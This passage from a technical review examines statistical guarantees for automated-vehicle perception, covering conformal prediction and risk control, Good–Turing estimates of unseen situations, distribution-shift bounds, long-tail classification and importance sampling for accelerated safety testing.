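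In *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to define the class. They work on segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, and extend the guarantee from coverage to losses such as the fraction of an object's pixels that the model misses. They first train the network to predict, for each image, the highest threshold that keeps this loss below the target, then remove its last layer and use the remaining features to define the class. On medical images of polyps, ordinary conformal risk control used a threshold of 0.276 for every image. The new method used 0.304 and 0.330 for two example images, which reduced the number of pixels wrongly marked as polyp.

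The guarantee covers every change of mix that is a non-negative weighted sum of the learned features. It is hard to relate these changes to what happens on a road. For example, nobody can tell from the features whether "more overturned lorries in fog" is covered. Even if it is, the calibration set needs enough such images for the answer to be useful.

Another way to avoid the theorem's limit is to assume that similar inputs have similar answers. The proof changes the label of one image but not those of its neighbours, which this smoothness assumption forbids. Statisticians have shown that under such assumptions coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ at every input as the sample grows. Gibbs and colleagues call these guarantees weak because they hold only in the limit and convergence is slow. If ten measurements, each with ten levels, describe a situation, there are ten billion combinations to sample.

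Localised methods give finite-sample guarantees for neighbourhoods of inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to calibration examples near a chosen point and guarantees coverage on average over new inputs near that point, but the calculation has to be repeated for every new point. In a later version that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the program draws a random point near the new image and weights the calibration images by their closeness to that point. Coverage then holds on average over the new images that could have led to the same point. If the engineer chooses a neighbourhood so small that it contains no calibration images, the new image carries nearly all the weight and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

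Stronger assumptions allow stronger guarantees. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input if the true relation is linear and the noise is normal with the same spread everywhere. These assumptions may fairly describe a radar's distance error over part of its range. The interval can then give good bounds on the distance to a lorry that the sensors have never detected before, provided that the radar responds to it as it does to other lorries.

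### Situations that nobody has sampled

If a team cannot say anything about the vehicle's behaviour in situations it has never seen, it can at least estimate how common they are together. Suppose the team has $n$ independent scenes and sorts them into kinds. Let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the combined share of all unseen kinds is

$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n} .$$

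I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The reasoning resembles the rank argument for conformal prediction. If one of the $n$ scenes is removed at random, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind appeared only once, which has probability $N_1/n$. Because the order of the scenes carries no information, the last scene was equally likely to be new when it arrived. The next scene is slightly less likely to be new, so the estimate is a little too high on average.

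In the earlier example, 10,000 kinds of rare situation each make up one image in a million. If everything else on the road is common, the only kinds that appear exactly once among a million random images are about 3,700 of these rare ones, so the estimate is 0.37%. The true figure is the same, because another 3,700 or so of the rare kinds do not appear at all, and each makes up one image in a million.

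The team can get a bound with a stated confidence by treating the first million images as a catalogue and drawing a second million. If 3,700 of the new images show kinds missing from the catalogue, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of images showing such kinds is about 0.38% with 95% confidence.

The estimate doesn't show how a detector performs in the unseen kinds. The detector may handle all of them well or miss every obstacle. A cautious engineer has to assume the worst and add 0.37% to the error rate, much as Peleska and colleagues do for classes of railway images that their sampling has not found. At ten images a second, that is about 130 images an hour.

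If the team has a finished detector and correct labels for the same million images, it should test the detector on them instead of using the Good–Turing estimate. A test with no errors bounds the average error rate at 3 in a million, and that average includes kinds of situations missing from the images. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging a list of situations from which engineers build targeted tests, because it shows how much of ordinary driving the list leaves out.

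The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It may be tiny if "lorry on its side" is one kind, but it rises if the team distinguishes lorries by colour, load and angle, because many more kinds then appear only once. If every image is its own kind, $N_1$ equals $n$ and the estimate is 100%. A coarse list looks more complete, but each kind is broader, so its few examples represent it less well. The estimate also doesn't account for severity. A harmless oddity such as a pink car counts the same as a lorry across two lanes, and a deadly situation that occurs once in ten billion images hardly affects the estimate.

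### When the conditions change

So far we have assumed that the new input comes from the same source as the examples, even if from a rare part of it. A guarantee at every input would also protect against any change in the mix of inputs, provided the right answer for each input stays the same. No useful method offers such a guarantee, so existing results either correct for a known change or limit the effect of an unknown one.

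If the team knows how much more or less common each input has become, it can restore the coverage guarantee by weighting the calibration scores accordingly. For example, if fog makes up 1% of the calibration images and 60% of the images in a wet November, each foggy image counts 60 times and each clear one about 0.4 times. Among 1,000 calibration images, about ten are foggy, and these now carry 60% of the weight. A new foggy image also has a weight of 60, which is 5.7% of the new total of 1,060. The method treats the new image's unknown score as infinite, so a target of 90% is still possible, but with a target of 95%, which leaves only 5%, every foggy image gets a set containing every class.

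Reweighting needs examples of everything that the new conditions contain. If the calibration set contains no fog, no weights can correct for fog in the new conditions. The team also has to know the weights. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that earlier methods took the true weights as known or assumed that the estimates had certain properties. Its own method estimates the weights from unlabelled images of the new conditions and allows for a specified uncertainty in them. A fleet can collect such images cheaply, but only after the conditions have changed.

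For unknown changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any data. The team fixes a weight $w_i$ for each calibration example in advance, with no example weighing more than the new one, and the coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the data set and the same data set with example $i$ and the new example swapped. If the examples are exchangeable, the swap changes nothing and the penalty is zero.

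In the fog example, with equal weights and no other change, each $d_i$ is $0.60 - 0.01 = 0.59$, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 31%. Actual coverage can fall almost that low. Prediction sets that cover 91% of clear images and no foggy ones have an average coverage of 90% on the calibration source but only 36% in the wet November. The bound reaches zero once fog makes up 91% of the images.

Harmless changes can also make the bound uninformative. If a new camera leaves a recognisable noise pattern in every image, $d_i$ is close to 1 and no useful guarantee remains, even if the detector works as well as before. The proof needs only the distance between the scores, which may be small. But measuring that distance requires labelled images from the new camera, which the team could use as a new calibration set. Giving more weight to recent examples helps when conditions change gradually, but it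 means relying on fewer examples.

The best-known bound of this sort for error rates comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010 in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Write $R_S(h)$ for the error rate of a model $h$ on the old source and $R_T(h)$ for its error rate on the new one. Then

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + D + \lambda .$$

$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the old source and on the new one. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single model in the class achieves. Let $h^*$ be that model. On the new source, $h$ is wrong only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong. $h$ and $h^*$ disagree at most $D$ more often on the new source than on the old one, and on the old source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining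 these facts gives the bound.

A team can estimate $D$ from unlabelled images, which is an advantage, but $D$ is large for a flexible class. If two networks in the class agree on clear images and disagree on foggy ones, $D$ is at least 0.59 in the fog example, so a detector with a measured error rate of 1% gets a bound of 60% or more. Again, this is close to the actual worst case, in which all the errors happen in fog. A team also cannot estimate $\lambda$ from unlabelled images. If a road marking has a different meaning in a new country, the images may look the same and $D$ may be near zero, even though every model that interprets the marking correctly at home gets it wrong in the new country.

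### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle could avoid relying on a guarantee outside its source if it could detect unfamiliar inputs, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. A detector can score each image for strangeness and flag those above a threshold set on familiar calibration images. The rank argument then limits the rate of false alarms, but not the rate of missed unfamiliar inputs. A detector that accepts 99% of familiar images could still miss nearly all images from an unfamiliar source if they resemble the ones it accepts.

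Zhen Fang and colleagues showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that a learner trained only on familiar examples generally cannot approach the best possible performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together if the two kinds of input can overlap. For example, a familiar lorry and a piece of machinery absent from the training data might look the same in fog. Whether it is better to answer "lorry" or raise an alarm depends on how common the machinery is, which the learner cannot determine from the training data.

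Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that learning is impossible for many common classes of models if the unfamiliar inputs can come from anywhere else. They also prove that it is possible under some conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a class of models rich enough to draw any boundary between those inputs. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that no training set comes close to covering the familiar ones. Other positive results restrict which unfamiliar distributions can occur, so an engineer who relies on them must know something in advance about situations the vehicle has never encountered.

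## Experiments that test the guarantees on images

Researchers have applied conformal prediction to object detectors since at least 2022, but their guarantees cover different errors. Suppose an image shows ten pedestrians and the detector finds six. One method might guarantee that the boxes around detected pedestrians are accurate 90% of the time, but that guarantee leaves out the four it missed. A guarantee on the share of pedestrians missed includes all ten. The difference matters for safety because a detector that reported only the easiest objects would score well on box accuracy.

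Unfamiliar images also seem to cause more misses than false boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites an experiment from *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023). A detector trained on one collection of road images ran on another. It missed 58.1% of the objects, and 13.2% of the boxes it reported were false.

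### Boxes around detected objects

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) gives each detected object a set of possible classes and then a margin around its box. The margin is the largest that any class in the set requires, so the vehicle does not need to know the true class. According to figures that Taylor and colleagues quote, the method covered 88% of boxes on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, against a target of 90%. An ensemble of separately trained networks, a common way to estimate uncertainty, covered 21%. Both figures include only objects the detector scored above a fixed threshold.

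Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on road scenes in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. They used 1,589 detected boxes from KITTI, 37,189 from BDD (another collection of driving images) and 4,931 from CODA (a collection of unusual road situations). In each of 100 runs, they calibrated on a random 80% of the boxes and tested on the rest.

A box has four sides, and each side gets its own range with a 10% chance of error. The chance that at least one side is wrong is at most the sum of the four, or 40%, so the guaranteed coverage for the whole box is only 60%. Measured coverage was between 69% and 75%, probably because errors on the four sides tend to occur together. This satisfies the guarantee, but at least a quarter of the detected objects extended beyond their margins. A 90% guarantee for the whole box requires 97.5% on each side,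 and therefore wider margins.

Ries and colleagues also scaled the margins by the detector's uncertainty estimate. On CODA, this raised the average overlap between the enlarged box and the true one from 44.8% to 50.6%, while coverage fell from 72% to 70%.

They describe CODA as a test under distribution shift because the detector was trained on BDD. But they apparently used CODA images for calibration as well as testing, in which case the guarantee's assumption held regardless of the detector's training data. They also restricted the test to the eight classes that CODA shares with BDD, which excluded any stranger objects on the road.

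### Guarantees that include missed objects

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), by Andéol, Fel and colleagues, was an early attempt to include missed objects. It used 3,414 images of railway signals taken from the driver's cab. According to Taylor and colleagues, the method keeps every box that scores at least 0.3 and enlarges the boxes until they cover enough of the real signals. An overlooked signal can then count as covered because a neighbouring box has grown over it, but the enlarged box is of little help to a driver who needs to know where the signal is.

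How much the boxes have to grow, measured by the stretch, depends on the coverage requirement. The stretch was 9.83 under a strict requirement and 1.56 when only the average share of uncovered pixels was limited. Enlarging boxes cannot help in an image that has none, and two of the three detectors in the study could not meet the error limit at all. The method also does not limit false alarms.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) also calibrate the score threshold in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. Their method, SeqCRC, uses conformal risk control to choose a threshold that keeps enough boxes, and then to set the margins and the class sets. The version that keeps the fewest boxes checks whether there are enough by comparing the number of boxes kept with the number of real objects. At this stage, an extra box on a shadow can make up for a missed pedestrian, and the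 margins later have to grow to compensate.

The published test used 2,500 COCO images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With 2% error allowed for the threshold step, SeqCRC kept 11.7 boxes per image and had a measured error of 1.9%. When Taylor and colleagues repeated this with the original code, they got 11.5 boxes and 2.0%. The class sets were much less useful because in one configuration they contained about 41 of COCO's 80 classes on average.

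The margins did not match those in the original paper. In that same configuration, Taylor and colleagues measured a stretch of 1.30 instead of 3.87. They suspect a software fault that misplaces boxes when the program processes several images together. In a small check on another configuration, processing eight images at a time raised the stretch from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54.

If they are right, the published guarantee held despite the fault. The calibration step measured how far off the boxes were and widened the margins to match, whatever the cause of the error. An engineer who checked only coverage would have missed the fault.

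SeqCRC doesn't limit false alarms either, and researchers rarely report them. Taylor and colleagues found one exception, in medicine. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2025) limits a detector's share of missed lung nodules to 10%. At that limit, the detector raised 2.25 false alarms per scan when the labels included only nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and 118 with a set of labels on which the radiologists agreed less.

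### One detector in different kinds of weather

In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues measured the same trade-off for road scenes. They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on COCO, and left it unchanged. Their adverse-weather images came from DAWN, a small collection of real traffic photographs. After they removed images with unclear labels, 889 remained: 256 in fog, 187 in rain, 243 in blowing sand and 203 in snow. They also took 8,090 images from BDD100K and sorted them into seven combinations of weather and time of day.

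For each image, they calculated the fraction of real objects that the detector missed. An object counted as found if a box of the same broad class (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) overlapped it by at least half of their combined area. They allowed an average miss rate of 20%.

They then randomly split the images from each condition into halves, keeping near-duplicates in the same half, set a threshold on one half and measured misses on the other. They repeated this 200 times. With about 128 foggy images for calibration, conformal risk control allows an average miss rate of 19.4% on those images, slightly below the budget.

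With a single threshold for all of DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of the splits. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the average over all four kinds of weather. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather brought the miss rates to between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Results were much worse at night, when a threshold set on clear days in BDD100K missed 28% to 36% of objects. The guarantee did not apply here because the calibration images came from different conditions. Separate thresholds for the night conditions brought misses back within the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, the upper figure is more than 1,000 false alarms a second. Tracking software would discard those that appear in only one frame, but if even a small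 share persisted, a planner could hardly use the remaining detections.

Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest that Taylor and colleagues kept. That left little room within the 20% budget for missed objects, which is probably why the guarantee required so many false boxes. To stay within the budget, the detector has to keep many boxes that it scores as almost certainly false. This detector cannot meet a 10% budget at any threshold, and even a 10% miss rate would be far too high for a vehicle.

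Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera image, but their estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from the other conditions. A vehicle that misclassifies fog as rain uses the wrong threshold and loses the guarantee. It could always use the most cautious threshold, but it would then be more cautious than necessary in clear weather.

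Their proposed alternative lets the user set the price. The user chooses $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. A second model then estimates the probability $p$ that each box is real. Keeping the box costs $1-p$ false alarms on average and dropping it costs $\lambda p$, so the cheaper choice is to keep it whenever

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 10$, the rule drops boxes whose probability of being real is below 9.1%. Taylor and colleagues fitted the second model on 21,831 BDD100K training images, and on other BDD100K images its probabilities were accurate to about 0.1 percentage points on average. In DAWN's fog the probabilities were too low, and 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut were real. The risk from dropping such a box is equivalent to 1.7 false alarms, compared with 0.83 for keeping it, so the rule wrongly drops boxes just below the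 cut. The vehicle can apply the rule without knowing the weather, but the accuracy of the probabilities still depends on the weather.

The rule does not yet have a guarantee on misses. Taylor and colleagues plan to add one by applying conformal risk control to $\lambda$ in each condition, which would again require the vehicle to identify the condition. They also plan to recalibrate the probabilities for fog and compare detectors of different sizes.

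The fog results come from only 256 photographs. Both random halves probably contain the same cameras, places and densities of fog, so the results show that a threshold works on images like those in DAWN, not that it works in fog generally.

### Rare classes

Weather gives an engineer a few large groups. Classes of object are harder, because there are many and most of them are rare. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied this with Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which some of the 1,081 species have thousands of images and others only a handful. The target was 90% coverage:

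| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species with coverage of 50% or less | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 | 90.7% |
| Scores adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 | 90.2% |
| Mixture of common and separate thresholds | 7.58 | about 106 | 90.8% |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 | 91.2% |

Overall coverage is nearly the same in every row, so it doesn't show that one method performs poorly on hundreds of species. The separate thresholds are nearly useless because they put every species with fewer than nine calibration images in every set, and 105 species had no calibration images. On iNaturalist, a larger collection of plants and animals, separate thresholds produced sets that averaged 7,430 of the 8,142 species.

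The adjusted scores divide the model's probability for a species by the species' share of all images. Suppose a common species makes up 10% of images and the model gives it a probability of 50%, while a rare one makes up 0.01% and gets 2%. The ratios are 5 and 200, so the rare species enters the set first. Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are exact, this rule gives the highest average coverage across species for a given average set size. This is because adding species $y$ to the set for image $x$ increases average coverage in proportion to $p(x \mid y)$ and average set size in proportion to $p(x)$, and the ratio of the two is $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$.

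They also gave extra weight to 33 species at risk of extinction, which raised those species' coverage but made the sets slightly larger. An engineer could weight pedestrians in the same way. However, the formal guarantee applies only to average coverage over all images. For the mixture of thresholds, the guaranteed coverage is only 80%, although measured coverage was above 90%.

The counts of neglected species are uncertain. In Pl@ntNet, 69% of species have fewer than ten test images, so many of the 421 species counted as neglected could have crossed the 50% threshold by chance. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on 330 species with 100 test images each, and found similar averages across species.

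Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, found the same pattern in versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100 in which common classes have many more images than rare ones. A single threshold covered common classes too often and rare ones not often enough. Using a separate threshold for each class on ImageNet gave sets with about 943 of the 1,000 classes. Their method makes it harder for common classes to enter a set when the model ranks them low. With one kind of score, it reduced the difference in coverage between common and rare classes from 7.5 percentage points to 1.2, but increased the average set from 15.4 classes to 17.9.

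Their results for individual classes are harder to interpret. A refined version of the method reduced the average distance between a class's coverage and the 90% target from about 19 percentage points to about 16. But the test collection has only 2,453 images for 1,000 classes. If every class had exactly 90% coverage and two test images, chance alone would produce an average distance of 16 points. A test with so few images per class cannot show whether a rare class has the right coverage.

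### When a group can get a certificate

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, published in September 2026, calculate how many images are enough for selective prediction, where a model answers only when it is confident. A team divides the inputs into $J$ groups and wants a certificate for each group that at most a share $\alpha$ of the answers are wrong. The chance that any of the certificates is false must be at most $\delta$. The groups share the allowed risk equally, so each gets its certificate if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its error rate, computed with confidence $1-\delta/J$, is at most $\alpha$. The validity of this test is not in question, but a team also wants to know how likely a good model is to pass. Priye and colleagues compute this from the model's true error rate. For a limit of 10% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the numbers of answered examples are:

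| Groups | True error rate | Examples per group for an 80% chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Testing 50 groups instead of one multiplies the number of examples needed per group by only 2.5. Moving the true error rate close to the limit multiplies it by another 30, because the test then has to distinguish 9% from 10%. Even a model that makes no errors needs at least 29 examples for one group, or 66 in each of 50 groups. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, which is closer to what a vehicle needs, an error-free model needs about 6,900 answered examples in each of 50 groups.

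A team that has too few examples of one group can merge it with others. In a test on requests to a home assistant, Priye and colleagues compared free merging with a rule that allowed merging only within the same kind of task. The rule reduced the share of requests with a certified answer by 17 to 25 percentage points. A team could merge overturned lorries in fog with all other foggy scenes and easily obtain a certificate, but the certificate would then apply only to foggy scenes as a whole.

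Priye works at the car-software company Rivian and Volkswagen Group Technologies, but none of the data come from driving. The only image test uses photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. With an error limit of 20%, a single certificate covered all the images, while separate certificates for the seven classes covered 72%. With a limit of 10%, the single certificate covered 52% and the separate certificates covered 46%.

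Priye and colleagues tested distribution shift on language data, using short requests that a program sorts by what the user wants. About 6% of the original requests fitted none of the program's categories. When they raised this share to 30%, the share of correct answers fell to 75.3%, far below the certified 90%. Reweighting the calibration examples with the exact change in frequencies raised it to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered 68.7% of requests, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, below the 90% target.

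They then left the requests unchanged and turned some of the program's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot repair this kind of shift because the inputs look the same as before. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the program answered only about half the requests. At 10%, no certificate was possible. A monitor that checked a sample of answers detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

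The equivalent in driving would be a detector that becomes less reliable on images it classes as normal, perhaps because a new kind of vehicle resembles an old one. The percentages from the language test are little help in estimating how often that happens on roads or how difficult it would be to correct.

### What random splits can test

In the image experiments, researchers mostly made sure that the guarantees' assumptions held. Taylor and colleagues calibrated and tested on random halves of the same images. Ding and colleagues replaced iNaturalist's standard split because its validation set has three images of every species, unlike the long-tailed data they wanted to test on. If coverage in such an experiment were far from the guaranteed level, the most likely cause would be chance or a programming error, because the theorem rules out most other causes. The miss rate of about 19% in fog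 is therefore mainly a check that the software applies the theorem correctly.

The number of false alarms is a more informative result, because no theorem predicts whether limiting the miss rate to 20% will produce 2 false alarms per image or 117. That number depends on the detector and the conditions, and a team can measure it only after collecting labelled images of those conditions. For overturned lorries in fog, conformal risk control with a 20% limit can set a threshold from as few as four images, provided that the detector finds every object in all four. But four images would give a very poor estimate of the false-alarm rate in those conditions, and adding foggy images without overturned lorries would not improve it.

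## Simulated and deliberately collected rare situations

An engineer who has only four images of overturned lorries in fog can search old recordings for more, stage the scene on a test track or simulate it. All three methods make the situation far more common in the test than on the road, so the failure rates differ. Importance sampling corrects for this if the engineer knows how much more often each situation occurs in the test than on the road.

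### Weighting each failure

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The engineer draws $n$ scenes from $q$, sets $f(x_i)$ to 1 if the vehicle fails in scene $x_i$ and to 0 otherwise, and weights each failure by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because $q$ cancels:

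$$\sum_x q(x)\, f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x) = R .$$

The cancellation works only if $q(x) > 0$ for every scene that can occur on the road and in which the vehicle can fail. If the test cannot produce some of these scenes, they drop out of the sum. The estimate is then too low, and the test results do not show the error.

Suppose one scene in a million shows an overturned lorry in fog, and the vehicle fails in 2% of such scenes. Random testing would find one of these failures in every 50 million scenes on average. If half the test scenes show such a lorry, 10,000 scenes yield about 100 failures. Each failure is weighted by the scene's real frequency divided by its test frequency, $0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002$. The estimated risk is then $100 \times 0.000002/10{,}000$, or one failure in 50 million scenes, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need about five billion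 scenes to collect as many failures.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the situation's share lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The 100 failures are the same, but their weights could be up to 100 times larger, so the risk is between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 500,000. If a scene lasts 20 seconds, the vehicle fails somewhere between once every 280,000 hours and once every 2,800 hours. If the limit is one failure in 100,000 hours, its failure rate could be anywhere from about a third of the limit to 36 times the limit. Simulating 100 times as many scenes would narrow the estimate of the 2% failure rate to between about 1.96% and 2.04%, but the risk would still be uncertain by a factor of 100.

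Only better information about exposure can reduce that uncertainty. If the true share is one in a million, a fleet has to record about 100 million random scenes to see 100 overturned lorries in fog, which would be enough to estimate the share to within about 20%. The fleet also needs a way to count the lorries without the detector under test, which would leave out the ones it misses.

### Accelerated testing in simulated traffic

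Researchers have mostly used importance sampling to test how vehicles respond to other traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to a collision, falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. It argues against trying to prove that a vehicle always behaves correctly, because running a red light may be the right way to escape an out-of-control lorry.

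Importance sampling becomes inefficient when a test changes many things at once, because the weights for the separate changes multiply. Suppose a simulator alters 100 independent decisions by other drivers, and each alteration raises the average squared weight by 10%. Together they raise it by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. A few runs then dominate the estimate, and the engineer needs so many runs that importance sampling may lose most of its advantage.

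Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering very few decisions. For each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle, their simulator multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. It then alters only the vehicle with the highest total, and only at moments when a crash is possible. That vehicle's manoeuvre comes from the mixture

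$$q = \varepsilon P + (1-\varepsilon) D ,$$

where $D$ favours dangerous manoeuvres. Since $q$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon P$, the mixture can produce every manoeuvre that $P$ can, and no single weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. The simulator altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the test vehicle.

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). In their basic experiment, 0.32% of runs in the altered traffic ended in a crash, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary simulated traffic, so each crash in the altered traffic counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash in ordinary traffic. The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence.

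| Test | Runs in ordinary simulated traffic | Runs in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first vehicle model (2021) | 44 million | 87,000 | 500 |
| Highway, second vehicle model (2021) | 141 million | 23,000 | 6,000 |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km (2023) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car on a highway test track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
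| Real car on an urban test track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the 2023 experiments, a poor choice of $q$ also led to an underestimated crash rate when the network was trained only on runs from its own current settings. If those runs stop including a certain manoeuvre, they also stop including the crashes that follow from it, so the network gets no signal to bring the manoeuvre back. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training runs under a fixed rule that chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

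"Unbiased" here means that the altered traffic gives the same crash rate, on average, as the ordinary simulated traffic. Whether real traffic would give that rate depends on the simulator. The 2021 simulator took its probabilities from recorded human driving on dry highways in daylight, which included about 14,000 lane changes. A kind of lane change that makes up fewer than 3 in 14,000 could easily be absent from the recordings. The simulator would then give it a probability of zero, and weighting the results could not correct for that. Fog and overturned lorries also have a probability of zero in the simulator.

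*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* improves on this with simulated traffic that reproduces real crash rates, crash types and severities. It also warns that people may drive differently around automated vehicles. If they do, deploying the vehicles changes $P$.

None of these results cover misperceptions. The track-test equipment could add virtual vehicles, rain and fog to the camera image, but the car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and did not have to detect them. The 2021 paper says it includes no perception tests and suggests that the method could be extended to perception if engineers could measure how hard a scene is to perceive and find a few variables that matter most. This may be difficult for camera images, where a reflection on a van's rear doors can matter as much as the density of the fog.

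### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also a problem for training, because most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous situations. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Training uses batches of examples to estimate how to change the network. Suppose only a share $\rho$ of the examples is informative, while the effects of the rest cancel out on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that, if the examples in both groups are about equally noisy, dropping the uninformative ones leaves the average change the same and reduces its variance by a factor of at least $1/\rho$. If one example in a million is informative, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

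The theorem suits the network that controls simulated traffic, because most moments in traffic cannot lead to a crash whatever the other drivers do. In the basic experiment of 2023, the training discarded 99.8% of all time steps. The theorem suits a detector less well, since images of upright lorries probably help it recognise overturned ones. For perception, Liu and Feng point instead to the imbalance between common and rare classes, which they say is often more than a million to one in driving. Existing remedies usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

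The same group's later work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes accelerated testing part of an independent examination for automated vehicles. The 2026 version of the examination has two parts. One resembles a driving test with set scenarios, and the other uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate and find unexpected failures. The examination assesses decisions by a vehicle whose systems are assumed to be "functionally sufficient and free of errors", so it does not cover the misperceptions that concern us here.

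Liu and colleagues also question the focus on rare situations, citing a finding that over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per kilometre. If 99% of kilometres driven were ordinary and 90% of crashes happened in them, the crash risk per kilometre would be 11 times higher in the remaining 1%.

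### Collections of rare scenes

Other researchers search recordings of real driving for rare scenes. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) introduced KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years. They chose scenarios by category: road closures, accidents, roadworks, night, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Night driving counts as rare here because the term means uncommon in earlier collections, not uncommon on the road. In nuScenes, for example, driving straight on and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres.

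The benchmark scores a model's planned path against several reference paths, some good and some bad. Seven driving models averaged between 2.74 and 5.06. Scores between 3 and 5 correspond to paths that ignore the instruction or have the wrong speed. The scores correlated at 0.59 with results from a simulation in which the model drives the car, so they are only a moderate guide even to simulated driving.

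Wagner and colleagues consider decision-making, rather than perception, the long-standing bottleneck. Some of the models they tested describe their reasoning before acting. In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, at least one described action differed from what the model then did, and the described actions were usually better. For example, a model might correctly describe part of its lane as closed and then plan to drive straight on. Perception evidently worked in such cases. The comparison is much less informative about scenes in which the model detected nothing unusual, because its description and its path could then agree and both be wrong.

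nuReasoning, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, is larger, with 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from several American cities. An AI model rated the difficulty of recorded clips from 1 to 10 using the front camera, and clips that scored at least 5 went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenarios. To qualify, an unusual object or event also had to change the vehicle's behaviour, for instance by making it brake or change lanes. Training on the collection improved models' answers to questions about driving scenes and also their planned paths.

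These selection rules can exclude the failures that matter most for perception. If a vehicle fails to detect debris beside its path and drives past without reacting, the clip does not meet the behaviour requirement. If the AI model also fails to detect the debris, the clip gets a low rating and no expert sees it. The 81.72% is the share of selected clips that were suitable, and it does not measure how many suitable clips the search missed.

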